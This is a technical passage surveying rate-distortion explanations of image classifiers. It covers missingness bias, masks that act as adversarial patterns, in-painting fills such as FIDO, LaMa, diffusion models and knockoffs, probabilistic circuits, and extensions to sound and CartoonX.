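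Blurring an entire picture still leaves a good deal of evidence for the classifier. Across 2,000 images, Agarwal and Nguyen found that the average confidence was still 0.32 after a full blur, compared with 0.001 for random guessing. When RDE uses a blur fill, the mask therefore needs to mark only what the blur destroyed, such as fine texture, and may omit large shapes that the classifier also uses.

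Noise had the lowest score, but this doesn't mean it is best at removing what it covers, because a patch of noise may also disturb the classifier's response to the rest of the picture. Grey evidently did this in one example, where "freight car" lost nearly all its probability although only the background was covered.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this kind of disturbance on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When a random half of each image was blacked out, the predictions were concentrated on a few unrelated labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, most of the new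 labels had little relation to the picture. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias and report similar conclusions for other fills.

They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so patches can be left out instead of covered. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction, and when the prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Its standard training hadn't included missing patches either, so an input can differ from the training data without greatly changing the model's prediction. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports a similar contrast, although ResNet-50's wrong labels for masked images were plausible in that study.

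Missingness bias also affects explanations. LIME, one of the methods in the earlier RDE comparisons, covers random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for all 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the rankings agreed barely more than random rankings would. The transformer's rankings agreed perfectly, but only because its patches were left out instead of filled with a colour.

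In a second, more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the top-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, removing regions in the order of its own LIME ranking did no better than removing them at random, because blacking out almost any region changed the prediction. For the transformer, following its own ranking changed predictions fastest, and removing regions at random changed few.

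They didn't test RDE, but a fill with this bias should make its masks larger. If black patches push most pictures towards "crossword puzzle", a mask for a flatworm has to keep enough pixels both to show the flatworm and to overcome that push. A picture of a crossword might need hardly any pixels, since the fill would supply much of the evidence. The size of the mask would then depend on how closely the fill resembles the labelled object.

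### Masks that work as adversarial patterns

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A mask search can't alter the pixels it keeps, but it can choose between the original value and the fill for every pixel. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has more than $10^{86}$ subsets of 51 pixels, about 5% of the total. The search picks among them by score alone, so it may find a pattern that scores well but has no visible connection with the object.

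Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found such patterns with a method closely related to RDE. It replaces pixels one at a time with the average value over the dataset, while trying to keep the classifier's confidence high. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with ten labels. For images classified with at least 99% confidence, an average of less than 5% of the pixels was enough to maintain that confidence.

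They also kept exactly 5% of the pixels in every test image and measured accuracy. For a network called ResNet18, the results were as follows:

| Images | Network that classifies them | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| complete | ResNet18 | 95.2% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen using this ResNet18 | the same ResNet18 | 94.8% |
| the same 5% | another ResNet18 | 25.8% |
| the same 5% | ResNet20 | 29.2% |
| the same 5% | VGG16 | 27.5% |
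| 5% of pixels, chosen at random | ResNet18 | 10.1% |

Four people who saw only 5% of the pixels in each of 100 images classified 19.2% of them correctly, against about 94% for people who see complete images. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed only 9% of an image, on average, to be at least 90% confident. The sufficient pixels followed the shape of the plate and the table behind it in an image of a pizza, and were in the sky in an image of a traffic light.

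Carter and colleagues argue that these subsets are real statistical patterns in the data, even though their poor transfer between networks suggests that they exploit peculiarities of one trained model. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of each training image, and a ResNet18 trained this way reached 95.0% accuracy on the matching test subsets. With randomly chosen pixels, it reached only 51.3%. A network can therefore learn to classify unseen images from these subsets, which it couldn't do if they were arbitrary quirks of the first model.

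The choice of pixels can itself convey the label, which makes another reading possible. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which sea and sky appear equally often in pictures of boats and of islands. If a selector shows only the sea for every boat and only the sky for every island, a classifier can get every picture right from features that contain no information about the label. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the network that selected the pixels had already classified each image, so its selection may have conveyed its answer. The new network's accuracy was almost identical to the original's, which fits either reading.

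If the patterns are real, a mask of scattered, meaningless pixels can be an accurate explanation of a strange classifier. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce sensible-looking explanations could then mislead. Likewise, a fill that produces tidier masks doesn't necessarily produce more accurate ones.

### Shapes that come from the mask

Random noise should be harder to exploit pixel by pixel than a fixed colour, because a pattern that depends on the exact values of neighbouring pixels is unlikely to raise the average score over many fills. But the kept pixels and their boundary with the noise are the same in every filled input. If the kept pixels are smooth and dark, the boundary is a clearly visible outline, and the search can shape it to raise the score.

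Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, point to an example from the Frank-Wolfe tests described above. Given a photograph of a bird, all four variants of the optimiser kept a set of pixels that forms a new bird's head, which isn't in the photograph. Wäldchen and colleagues call this a superstimulus. A sensitivity map of the same photograph, made without the optimiser, shows no such head.

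The paper on Merlin-Arthur classifiers gives a simple example of the effect. It starts with a completely black image, keeps the pixels inside a cat-shaped outline, and fills the rest with noise. The result shows a black cat on a noisy background, and a classifier can detect the cat even though the original image contained nothing. A fill that took the kept pixels into account would probably be black too, and the cat would disappear. Wäldchen and colleagues give no classifier scores for this illustration, and the bird example is a single photograph, so neither shows how often RDE masks contain invented shapes.

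However, the bird example weakens the evidence from the earlier noise tests. A mask whose outline forms a second bird's head would preserve the score very well with only a few original pixels, and a better optimiser would be more likely to find such a mask.

It is possible to prevent new outlines without a generative model, by restricting the mask. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) does this with a method called ShearletX. Like CartoonX, it masks coefficients instead of pixels. Each shearlet coefficient measures how strongly the image matches a small pattern with a particular position, scale and orientation. The paper identifies artefacts with artificial edges, meaning edges in the explanation that the original image doesn't have, and proves that a mask on the shearlet coefficients cannot create any:

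$$WF(\hat{x}) \subset WF(x)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the masked image, and $WF$ is the wavefront set, which records where an image has edges and in which directions they run. The result depends on how fast the coefficients shrink as the patterns become finer. They shrink very fast in a smooth area and slowly along an edge. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number no larger than a fixed limit, so coefficients that shrink fast still shrink fast, and a smooth area stays smooth. A pixel mask can jump from 1 to 0 anywhere, so it can create an edge in a smooth area such as a clear sky.

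The theorem applies to continuous images, where patterns can become infinitely fine. Digital images have a smallest scale, so the theorem is only a guide for them, although *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* reports that experiments on digital images agree with it. The theorem also allows any selection of the edges already in the image. A search could in principle keep only the edges in a tangle of branches that together look like a bird. A photograph with half its edges smoothed away is also still unlike the training data, so the broader objection about unconstrained behaviour remains.

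### Models that behave differently on filled inputs

Unusual behaviour on filled inputs can also be deliberate. Anyone who controls a model's design can decide how it treats inputs that never occur in normal use. In the goose example, the owner could pick whichever of the four formulas has the most reassuring explanation, without losing any accuracy.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier can base its decisions on race while its explanations rank an unrelated feature as the most important. On real criminal records, this happened for every test record with LIME and for 84% with SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values. They used tables of personal data rather than images, and didn't test RDE. But in the Connect Four paper, Wäldchen and colleagues argue that the same weakness affects all the post-hoc attribution methods they consider,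 because these methods rely on inputs outside the data distribution. Researchers were still proposing defences for LIME and SHAP in 2025, including *SHLIME*.

An ordinary accuracy test can't reveal the manipulation, because it uses real data, on which the model behaves as usual. More realistic fills should make it harder for a model to treat filled inputs differently from real ones. But Wäldchen and colleagues note in the Merlin-Arthur paper that the fills would have to match the true data distribution very precisely to make explanations independent of how the model behaves outside that distribution.

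### Training on incomplete inputs

One remedy is to include inputs with missing patches in training, since the problem arises because training didn't cover them. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with a random half of the image patches blacked out. Its predictions became much more stable when patches were missing. Removing patches in the order given by its own LIME ranking also now changed its predictions faster than following the other rankings, including the random one. However, the retrained network is a different model, so its explanations may not apply to the original.

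Carter and colleagues tried a milder version, in which each pixel had a 20% chance of being set to zero during both training and testing. ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.2% to 94.2%, but its accuracy on corrupted versions of the images rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The sufficient subsets also grew. People recognised larger subsets more easily, so Carter and colleagues take this growth as a sign that the network relied less on meaningless patterns, though they consider the method only a partial remedy.

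Wäldchen and colleagues go further in their Connect Four study by training neural networks to handle missing information. In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into a grid, and the first to line up four wins. The networks were trained to play with the colours of some pieces hidden. The input always showed which squares were occupied, so the networks could still make legal moves. Because they had encountered hidden colours in training, a colour could be removed without a fill to replace it.

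Training with hidden colours made the networks weaker players. In 1,000 games against a standard search program, with every colour visible, a network trained on full information won 93.6%. A network trained with up to half of the colours hidden won 66.0%, and one trained with up to all of them hidden won 46.9%.

Wäldchen and colleagues then tested explanations on 500 positions in which the network was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They took the correct explanation to be the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four. In at least 75% of positions, Shapley values, calculated with at most half of the colours hidden, ranked at least two of these pieces in the top three. An RDE-style search with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm generally did worse. When it could keep only a few pieces, it tended to find either all three or none.

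The relaxed mask is part of the reason. Its entries between 0 and 1 gave the network partly coloured pieces, which were absent from its training data. These inputs almost always led to the right move, but the network's move sometimes changed when Wäldchen and colleagues rounded the mask to make each colour fully visible or fully hidden. Relaxing the mask can therefore take the search to inputs outside the training data, even when every binary mask gives inputs within it.

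The search also often found pieces that suggested the winning move for another reason. This may be less of a failure than it appears in the test, because a network can have more than one sufficient reason for a move. In a separate tournament, each explanation method chose which half of the colours to show the network before its move. The RDE-style search was among the three best methods, which performed about equally well.

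Including incomplete inputs in training doesn't guarantee sensible outputs for them. The network trained with up to all of the colours hidden still gave essentially random outputs in many positions when more than half were hidden. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that the best move is ill-defined with so little information, and that the training objective therefore hardly constrained the output. They suggest adding an "I don't know" output to a classifier and training it to give that output rather than a wrong one.

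Information is also harder to hide in a photograph than in a Connect Four position. Random arrangements of Connect Four pieces can be valid positions, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so closely related that a network can often infer the hidden ones. Hiding random pixels during training may therefore do little to prepare the network for information that is really missing. An RDE search also selects its masks by optimisation, and a network that works well with random masks may still respond strangely to optimised ones. For a classifier already in use that nobody wants to retrain, the remaining options are to restrict the mask, as ShearletX does, or to change the fill.

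## Filling the gaps with an in-painting model

Chang and colleagues define the score without certain pixels as the average score over all plausible completions of the picture, and they estimate this average with two substitutions. An in-painter $G$ replaces the true distribution of the missing pixels, which nobody knows, and a few samples from $G$ replace the average over all completions. In the notation of Heiß and colleagues, the filled input is

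$$z = x \odot s + G(x,s,n) \odot (1-s),$$

where $n$ stands for the random numbers that make one completion differ from the next. Although $x$ appears inside $G$, the in-painter may use only the pixels that the mask keeps. Otherwise it could copy the missing part from the original, and every mask would have zero distortion.

Heiß and colleagues put this filled input into the RDE objective:

$$L(s) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_n\big[(\Phi(x)-\Phi(z))^2\big] + \lambda\|s\|_0.$$

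Here $\|s\|_0$ is the number of nonzero mask entries. This count jumps as soon as an entry leaves zero, so it provides no useful gradient, and Heiß and colleagues replace it with the sum $\|s\|_1$. The two are equal for a mask of zeros and ones but differ considerably for a soft mask. For example, an entry of 0.01 adds a penalty of $\lambda$ under $\|s\|_0$ and $0.01\lambda$ under $\|s\|_1$.

Unlike noise, the in-painter's fills depend on the mask. Dropping one more pixel also changes how the in-painter fills the other gaps, because it has one fewer known pixel to work from.

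Distortion includes the variance in scores across fills, so it can be high even when the average score is unchanged. RDE therefore favours masks for which nearly every plausible completion gets about the original score.

### Why the mask should be binary

An in-painter requires each pixel to be marked as known or missing. A mask entry of 0.5 marks a pixel as neither, since it makes the pixel half-transparent.

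If the in-painter treats every pixel with a non-zero mask entry as known, a mask with every entry at 0.01 gives it the complete picture for 1% of the penalty on a mask of all ones. If it treats these pixels as missing, the filled input shows a faint copy of the original over invented content, such as a translucent goose over an empty lake, which is no more realistic than a grey patch.

One can also round the mask at some threshold before in-painting. Chang and colleagues tried this with Fong and Vedaldi's soft masks, and the explanations depended heavily on the threshold.

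Heiß and colleagues describe a soft-mask version of their objective and report that the mask entries end up near 0 or 1 in practice, but the search must still pass through soft masks. For their audio experiments, they used FIDO's approach, which searches over the probability of keeping each part of the input and draws binary masks from those probabilities.

### One step of the search

FIDO stores a keep probability $\theta_i$ for each pixel, and the final $\theta$ is the explanation. Each step of the search goes as follows:

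1. Draw a small batch of masks, keeping pixel $i$ with probability $\theta_i$ independently of the others.
2. Give each mask and its kept pixels to the in-painter, and get a fill.
3. Combine the kept pixels with the fill and run the classifier on the result.
4. Compute the loss from the classifier's score and the number of kept pixels, and average it over the batch.
5. Adjust every $\theta_i$ in the direction that lowers the loss.

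The last step has a difficulty. Raising $\theta_i$ from 0.70 to 0.71 usually leaves a given draw unchanged, and occasionally flips it from 0 to 1. There is no slope to follow. The concrete distribution gets around this by replacing the coin flip with a smooth function of $\theta_i$ and a random number $u_i$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1:

$$s_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_i}{1-\theta_i} + \log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}\right]\right).$$

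The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $t$ is a setting called the temperature. With $\theta_i = 0.7$ and $t = 0.1$, the formula gives 0.99 if $u_i = 0.4$, so the pixel is almost fully kept, and 0.07 if $u_i = 0.25$. The result is above one half exactly when $u_i$ is greater than 0.3, which happens 70% of the time, matching $\theta_i$. Because the formula is smooth, the search can compute how a small change in $\theta_i$ affects $s_i$.

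At a temperature of 1, the first draw would have given 0.61, a half-transparent pixel that an in-painter can't use. A low temperature makes the masks more nearly binary but the gradients more erratic, since most entries then barely change with $\theta_i$ and a few change sharply. FIDO uses a temperature of 0.1, which still leaves about 11% of the entries partly transparent, between 0.1 and 0.9, when $\theta_i = 0.5$. Chang and colleagues call the resulting gradients biased because they are computed for these slightly soft masks rather than for binary ones.

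The gradient also depends on how accurately the in-painter predicts the original pixels. If the fill is held fixed, raising $s_i$ moves pixel $i$ from its filled value towards its original value. When the two values are equal, changing $s_i$ doesn't affect the score, so only the penalty for keeping the pixel acts on $\theta_i$, and the search drops the pixel.

Chang and colleagues start every probability at 0.5 and run 300 batches with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.05. One image takes about a minute on a single GPU. Batches of fewer than four masks gave unsatisfactory maps, which they attributed to noisy gradients. In the examples they show, four different random seeds produced similar maps.

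FIDO adjusts a 56 by 56 grid of values and enlarges it to 224 by 224, so it chooses 3,136 numbers rather than a separate probability for each of the 50,176 pixels. An additional penalty discourages differences between neighbouring values. When Chang and colleagues left out this penalty, even their best in-painter left some small artefacts outside the object, and a mean-colour fill needed a coarser grid to avoid them. FIDO's tidy maps are therefore partly due to these restrictions on the mask and partly due to the change of fill.

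### Log-odds instead of distortion

FIDO measures the classifier's confidence in label $c$ by the log-odds, $\ell_c = \log p_c - \log(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the label. With masks in which 1 means "keep", its deletion and preservation searches should minimise, respectively,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_c(z) + \lambda\|1-s\|_1\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[-\ell_c(z) + \lambda\|s\|_1\big].$$

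The published equations swap the two size penalties. They penalize the preservation search for each pixel it drops, although the paper defines the filled image as keeping a pixel when its entry is 1. As written, that search would have little reason to drop anything, and the deletion search could drop the whole picture without penalty. The published maps mark small regions, so the error is probably in the notation and not in the code.

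The log-odds in FIDO's objective grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Suppose the original photograph has a "goose" probability of 0.9, which is a log-odds of 2.2. A filled image at 0.99 has a log-odds of 4.6, and one at 0.999 has 6.9. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the value in most of FIDO's experiments, the gain from 0.99 to 0.999 offsets the penalty for 2,300 extra pixels, or nearly 5% of the image. RDE would never add those pixels, because they move the probability further above the original's 0.9. FIDO's masks may therefore contain pixels that strengthen the prediction but aren't needed to preserve it.

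Measuring distortion in log-odds makes the search for a mask easier to start. If a poor early mask lowers the "goose" probability to 0.001, a small rise in the classifier's raw score for "goose" hardly changes that probability, so a squared difference of probabilities has almost no gradient. The log-odds rise by exactly as much as the raw score. Heiß and colleagues avoid the same problem by computing distortion from raw scores.

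This objective also differs from the average that motivated the method, because FIDO averages the log-odds of the completions rather than their probabilities. One very confident completion can therefore outweigh a doubtful one. If two completions have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.5, for example, their average probability is 0.75, but their average log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.97.

Chang and colleagues preferred preservation because its maps had fewer artefacts. The in-painter may be part of the reason, since it mostly paints background in a preservation search, and they suggest that background texture may be easier for a generative model to fit.

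### GANs, autoencoders and LaMa

The simplest fill that takes the kept pixels into account is a local average. Chang and colleagues' version gives each missing pixel the mean of the kept pixels in a 15-by-15 window around it. They compare it with a variational autoencoder trained for image completion and with the developers' pretrained version of the contextual-attention GAN. When they removed random pixels from 1,000 images, the classifier's probability for the correct label was highest when the autoencoder or the GAN filled the gaps.

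Using the mean of the autoencoder's output gave better results than sampling from it, but makes the fill less faithful to the derivation. If the missing area could plausibly be dark reeds or bright water, the mean is a grey mixture of the two, and the search never includes either possibility.

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) uses a more recent in-painter called LaMa. The paper's version of LIME fills the covered regions with LaMa and can enlarge them first. LaMa is fairly small, with 27 million parameters. It uses Fourier transforms, which express an image as a sum of waves, so even its early layers can use information from across the whole image. Lindl and colleagues acknowledge that diffusion models and transformers in-paint better, but consider them too computationally demanding for LIME, which typically needs about 1,000 filled images per explanation.

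They measured the realism of the fills with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). This runs two collections of images through a classifier, fits a Gaussian to the features in a late layer for each collection, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. Lower is better. Lindl and colleagues compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 filled versions of them:

| Fill | FID |
|---|---|
| LaMa | 6.7 |
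| mean colour of each region | 30.5 |
| DeepFill | 56.5 |

DeepFill is the family of in-painters that began with the contextual-attention GAN used in FIDO. It did worse than flat patches of colour, so using an in-painter doesn't guarantee realistic images. This may be partly because the masks cover many irregular regions at once, or because of the particular implementation of DeepFill.

LaMa's low FID is also less reassuring because the filled images are versions of the same photographs, so an in-painter that restored each original would get a perfect score. Lindl and colleagues show LaMa nearly doing this with a picture of rose hips. The mask left a thin rim of the fruit uncovered, and LaMa painted the rose hips back in. It no longer did so when the mask was enlarged by eight pixels on every side.

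This remedy suits large regions but not the scattered masks of a pixel search. An eight-pixel margin turns a single missing pixel into a 17-by-17 gap of 289 pixels. A few hundred scattered gaps would leave hardly any kept pixels.

### Diffusion models

Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, use the in-painting version of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that takes a text prompt along with the kept pixels and the mask. They take relevance maps from existing methods rather than using the model to search for masks. They then repaint the most relevant area as the classifier's second-ranked label and check whether the prediction changes to that label.

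The prompt changes the distribution the fill is drawn from. With the prompt "duck", the model paints what is likely given the kept pixels and the presence of a duck. This is suitable for testing whether the prediction can change to "duck". In an RDE search, however, the prompt "goose" would put a goose into the gap, so almost any mask would appear sufficient.

Medical in-painters can have the same problem without a prompt. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists earlier work that removes tumours from scans or replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. A model that always paints healthy tissue is useful for testing how the classifier would respond if the patient were well. But it doesn't sample from the distribution of scans that share the kept pixels, because some of those scans show disease.

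The main obstacle to using diffusion models inside a mask search is how long they take to run. Cohen and colleagues put in-painting-based attribution at 300 iterations or more, compared with ten for their own test. If one fill took a second, 300 iterations of FIDO with four masks per batch would need 1,200 fills, or 20 minutes. The 128,000 filled images that Kolek and colleagues used for one noise-based explanation would take about 36 hours.

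### Knockoffs

An in-painter that paints the most likely content may reproduce much of what the mask removed. Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, try to avoid this with knockoffs, which statisticians developed to identify the variables that matter in a dataset. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable. Swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs leaves the overall distribution of the data unchanged, and the knockoffs contain no information about the label beyond what the original variables provide. Within these constraints, the knockoffs should resemble the originals as little as possible.

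Popescu and colleagues make a knockoff of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time. They set the first pixel to zero, pass the image through a variational autoencoder, and take that pixel's value from the output. They then move to the next pixel, starting from the partly changed image, until they have replaced all 784. Afterwards they run FIDO with this one knockoff image as the fill for every mask.

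The method conditions on different information than an in-painter does. When the autoencoder computes the first pixel, the rest of the original digit is still visible, including parts that a later mask will drop. The guarantee of realistic images also applies only to a set of pixels chosen in advance, whereas FIDO chooses the set by examining the scores for this image and its knockoff.

The knockoffs tended to be either a typical example of the same digit or a different, complementary digit. If the knockoff of a 3 is an 8, the two differ in the strokes on the left, and the explanation marks the blank area there that makes the digit a 3. If the knockoff is another 3, the explanation is hard to interpret. Popescu and colleagues tested only MNIST digits and leave natural photographs to later work.

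### Training the in-painter with the explainer

In *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023) train the in-painter together with a selector, a network that chooses the mask. In their method, DoRaR, the selector picks a fixed number of units, for example four squares of 4 by 4 pixels. One generator rebuilds the image from the selected units, and a second rebuilds it from the rest. The selector learns to make the first image easy for the original classifier to recognise and the second one hard.

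Unlike an ordinary in-painter, these generators learn to fill in images so that they get the right label as well as resemble the original. The selection can therefore convey the label, as in the example of boats and islands. For instance, the generator could learn to paint a 3 whenever the selector picks the top left corner. Qin and colleagues show that an earlier method reaches 72% accuracy from a single irrelevant pixel this way, although it used a retrained classifier instead of a generator.

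DoRaR has two defences against leakage. Before the generator receives the image, DoRaR fills the unselected area with pixel values drawn at random from the training images, which makes the position of the selected squares harder to detect. It also penalises selections when the rest of the image still allows a correct prediction, because a selection that merely encodes the label leaves out most of the real evidence. Neither defence rules out leakage entirely, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge for the first.

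The generator also redraws the whole image, including the selected squares, so the kept pixels may change and its output isn't a filled input in the RDE sense. The advantage is speed, since a trained selector needs no search for each new image.

### Exact averages with probabilistic circuits

Some simpler models don't require sampling. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) models the data with a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that represents a probability distribution. If the circuit's structure meets certain conditions, one pass through it gives the probability of any set of known features, however many others are missing.

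Wang and colleagues look for the set of at most $k$ features with the highest expected prediction, which is the classifier's average score over all completions, weighted by their probability. They can calculate this exactly for some classifiers, such as decision trees and forests of trees, but they don't list ordinary neural networks among them.

The expected prediction also gives a guarantee about the label. Suppose the classifier says "yes" when its score reaches a threshold $T$, and no completion can score above $U$. If the average score is $E$, the probability that a completion keeps the label "yes" is greater than

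$$\frac{E-T}{U-T}.$$

With $T = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and $E = 0.95$, at least 90% of the completions keep the label. This guarantee is the δ-relevance of a kept set, except that the missing inputs are sampled conditionally on the kept ones instead of by coin flips. The bound is useful because the exact probability is hard to compute even for very simple models.

Computing the RDE distortion exactly also requires the average of the squared score. For a single decision tree this is no harder, because squaring the value at each leaf gives another tree. For a forest, the computation must cover every pair of trees.

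Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much a claim of sufficiency depends on the fill. On MNIST images of 3s and 5s, they used Anchors to search for sets of pixels that preserve the label with probability 0.95, as estimated from Anchors' own perturbations of the image. When they completed the images with samples from the circuit instead, these sets preserved the label only 66% of the time on average. Sets of the same size from their own search reached 86%, but that search had an advantage because it used the same circuit that generated the test samples.

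The search adds one pixel at a time and keeps the five best candidate sets at each size. Even on black-and-white digits, searching for sets of up to 30 pixels took 347 seconds per image on 16 processor threads. The averages are exact only relative to the circuit, which is itself a model learned from data.

The table below shows how each model fills the gaps. The timings come from Chang et al., Qin et al. and Wang et al., who used different data and hardware.

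| Model | What it receives | Variety of fills | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-attention GAN | kept pixels, mask | one per mask | about a minute per FIDO explanation |
| Autoencoder at its mean | kept pixels, mask | one per mask | one network pass per fill |
| LaMa | kept pixels, mask | one per mask | one network pass per fill |
| Stable Diffusion | kept pixels, mask, text prompt | many per mask | many network passes per fill |
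| Knockoff image | the original image | one for all masks | one network pass per pixel, once per image |
| DoRaR generator | selected pixels, random pixel values | varies with the random values | 0.17 seconds per 100 MNIST digits, after training |
| Probabilistic circuit | kept features | exact average, or many samples | 10,000 MNIST samples per second |

### Masks that in-painters handle badly

People usually use in-painters to remove a tourist or a scratch from a photograph, so developers train them on compact holes in otherwise complete pictures. A mask search produces very different gaps. FIDO, for example, drops individual pixels, while the autoencoder that Popescu and colleagues used as an in-painter had learned to fill 7-by-7-pixel squares. Cohen and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion struggles with isolated missing pixels, and they switched to 16-by-16-pixel patches.

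The gaps also change during the search. When every keep probability is 0.5 and the draws are independent, a missing pixel has on average four known neighbours out of eight, and filling it is little more than interpolation. If the probabilities fall to 0.05, the average drops to 0.4, and the in-painter has to generate nearly everything. Heiß and colleagues trained their in-painter on random binary masks, which are closer to the masks used in the search. But an optimised mask may still concentrate its few kept pixels in one place, which random masks almost never do.

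Very large gaps also cause problems. Cohen and colleagues limit their repainting to half of the image, because beyond that Stable Diffusion often gets the desired label by simply adding another object. A good rate-distortion explanation keeps only a small fraction of the image, so the in-painter has to fill far more than half. Their prompt makes the problem worse, but any in-painter can fill the rest in many different ways when only a goose's beak is left.

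Another weakness is the seam between the kept pixels and the fill. The kept pixels are unchanged, so a slight mismatch in colour or sharpness leaves an edge. Scattered masks create more of these edges. A kept square of 50 by 50 pixels has a border 200 pixels long, while the same 2,500 pixels scattered singly have a total border of 10,000. A search could shape these edges to raise the score, as it can with noise, though a good in-painter makes them fainter.

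### Errors in the modelled distribution

Many in-painters give only one fill for each mask. Lindl and colleagues describe LaMa and DeepFill as functions of the image and the mask, with no random input. With such in-painters, the average in the RDE objective covers a single completion. Suppose that 60% of the plausible completions around a goose's head show water and 40% show grass, and that the classifier's score is 0.9 with water, as in the original image, and 0.4 with grass. The true distortion is $\frac12 \cdot 0.4 \cdot 0.5^2 = 0.05$. An in-painter that always paints water gives a distortion of 0, and one that always paints grass gives 0.125. Drawing new masks at each step of the search varies the fills, but it doesn't show how much the completions vary for the final mask.

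The in-painter's training data may also be a poor match for the classifier's. Lindl and colleagues use LaMa, which was trained on scenes and celebrity faces, to explain a classifier trained on the thousand labels of ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues had to leave out ImageNet labels that Stable Diffusion can't depict reliably. Heiß and colleagues would train the in-painter on the classifier's training data. They think it is reasonable to ask for that data in most situations, but not when the classifier comes as part of a finished software package.

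More samples don't correct these errors, because they only bring the estimate closer to the average under the in-painter's distribution, which can still be far from the true average. For scores between 0 and 1, the resulting error in the distortion is at most $\tau/2$, where $\tau$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of completions.

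However, nobody knows $\tau$ for an image in-painter. Measuring it would require many real photographs with exactly the same kept pixels, and the data contains only one. FID can't replace it, because FID compares whole collections of images rather than the possible completions of one image. Even if $\tau$ could be measured, the bound may be useless, since a faint difference in pixel noise can bring $\tau$ close to 1 when the pictures look identical.

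The search can make the error worse. It looks through a huge number of masks for ones with low measured distortion, and some will score low only because the in-painter happens to fill the gaps with content that keeps the classifier's output close to the original. An in-painter that is accurate on average over random masks may therefore be much less accurate for the mask chosen as the explanation.

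## Rate-distortion explanations of sound and radio maps

A single pixel means little to a person, and a single value from a digital sound recording means even less. A four-second note sampled 16,000 times per second contains 64,000 values, and an explanation that kept only 500 of them would sound like crackling. When Heiß and colleagues extended in-painted RDE beyond photographs, they therefore masked the frequencies of a sound, and the buildings and signal measurements on a city map. Kolek and colleagues later built this idea into a general form of RDE.

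### Masks on coefficients

The general form writes the input as

$$x = f(h_1, \dots, h_k),$$

where the $h_i$ are the components of some description of the input, and $f$ turns the description back into the input itself. The mask has one entry per component, and the filled input is

$$y = f\big(s \odot h + (1-s) \odot v\big).$$

An in-painter now has to produce plausible components, $v = G(h, s, n)$. If the $h_i$ are pixels and $f$ leaves them unchanged, this is the earlier formula. A component can also be a group of numbers that the mask keeps or drops together, such as the three colour values of a pixel or all the pixels of a building.

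For sound, $f$ can be the inverse Fourier transform. The Fourier transform describes a sound as a sum of pure tones, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the point in its cycle where it starts). Masking the tones one by one shows which frequencies a classifier needs. Grouping all the magnitudes into one component and all the phases into another reduces the mask to two entries, which show whether the classifier needs the magnitudes, the phases or both. Kolek and colleagues call such a question an interpretation query.

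The size of an explanation can depend on how the input is described. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with points in a plane. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for points whose direction from the origin is between 30° and 60°, and the input is (0.5, 0.5), at 45°. Keeping one coordinate and drawing the other at random between −1 and 1 preserves the output only 29% of the time. If the point is described by its angle and distance instead, keeping the angle alone always preserves the output. Someone who tried only the original coordinates would conclude that the classifier needs both components.

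### CartoonX

CartoonX applies this general form to photographs, with wavelet coefficients as the components. It searches for a simplified picture, made of smooth areas and a few sharp edges, that preserves the prediction. It then multiplies the wavelet coefficients of a greyscale version of the photograph by the mask and converts the result back into an image.

Readers can easily mistake the result for an ordinary map of important pixels. An area that is black in the explanation may still matter, because it may have been black in the photograph. A blurred area may matter only in low resolution, or it may remain only because keeping it adds almost nothing to the sparsity penalty. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* describes these blurred areas as difficult to interpret and removes them by adding a second penalty on the sum of the explanation's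 pixel values, which is high for a large blur.

Kolek and colleagues consider CartoonX particularly useful for explaining wrong predictions. A network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". They see a man holding a baby in the CartoonX picture, and suggest that the network associates diapers with babies, and babies with the man's pose. This is plausible, but they inferred it from a blurred picture and didn't test it, for example by changing the pose.

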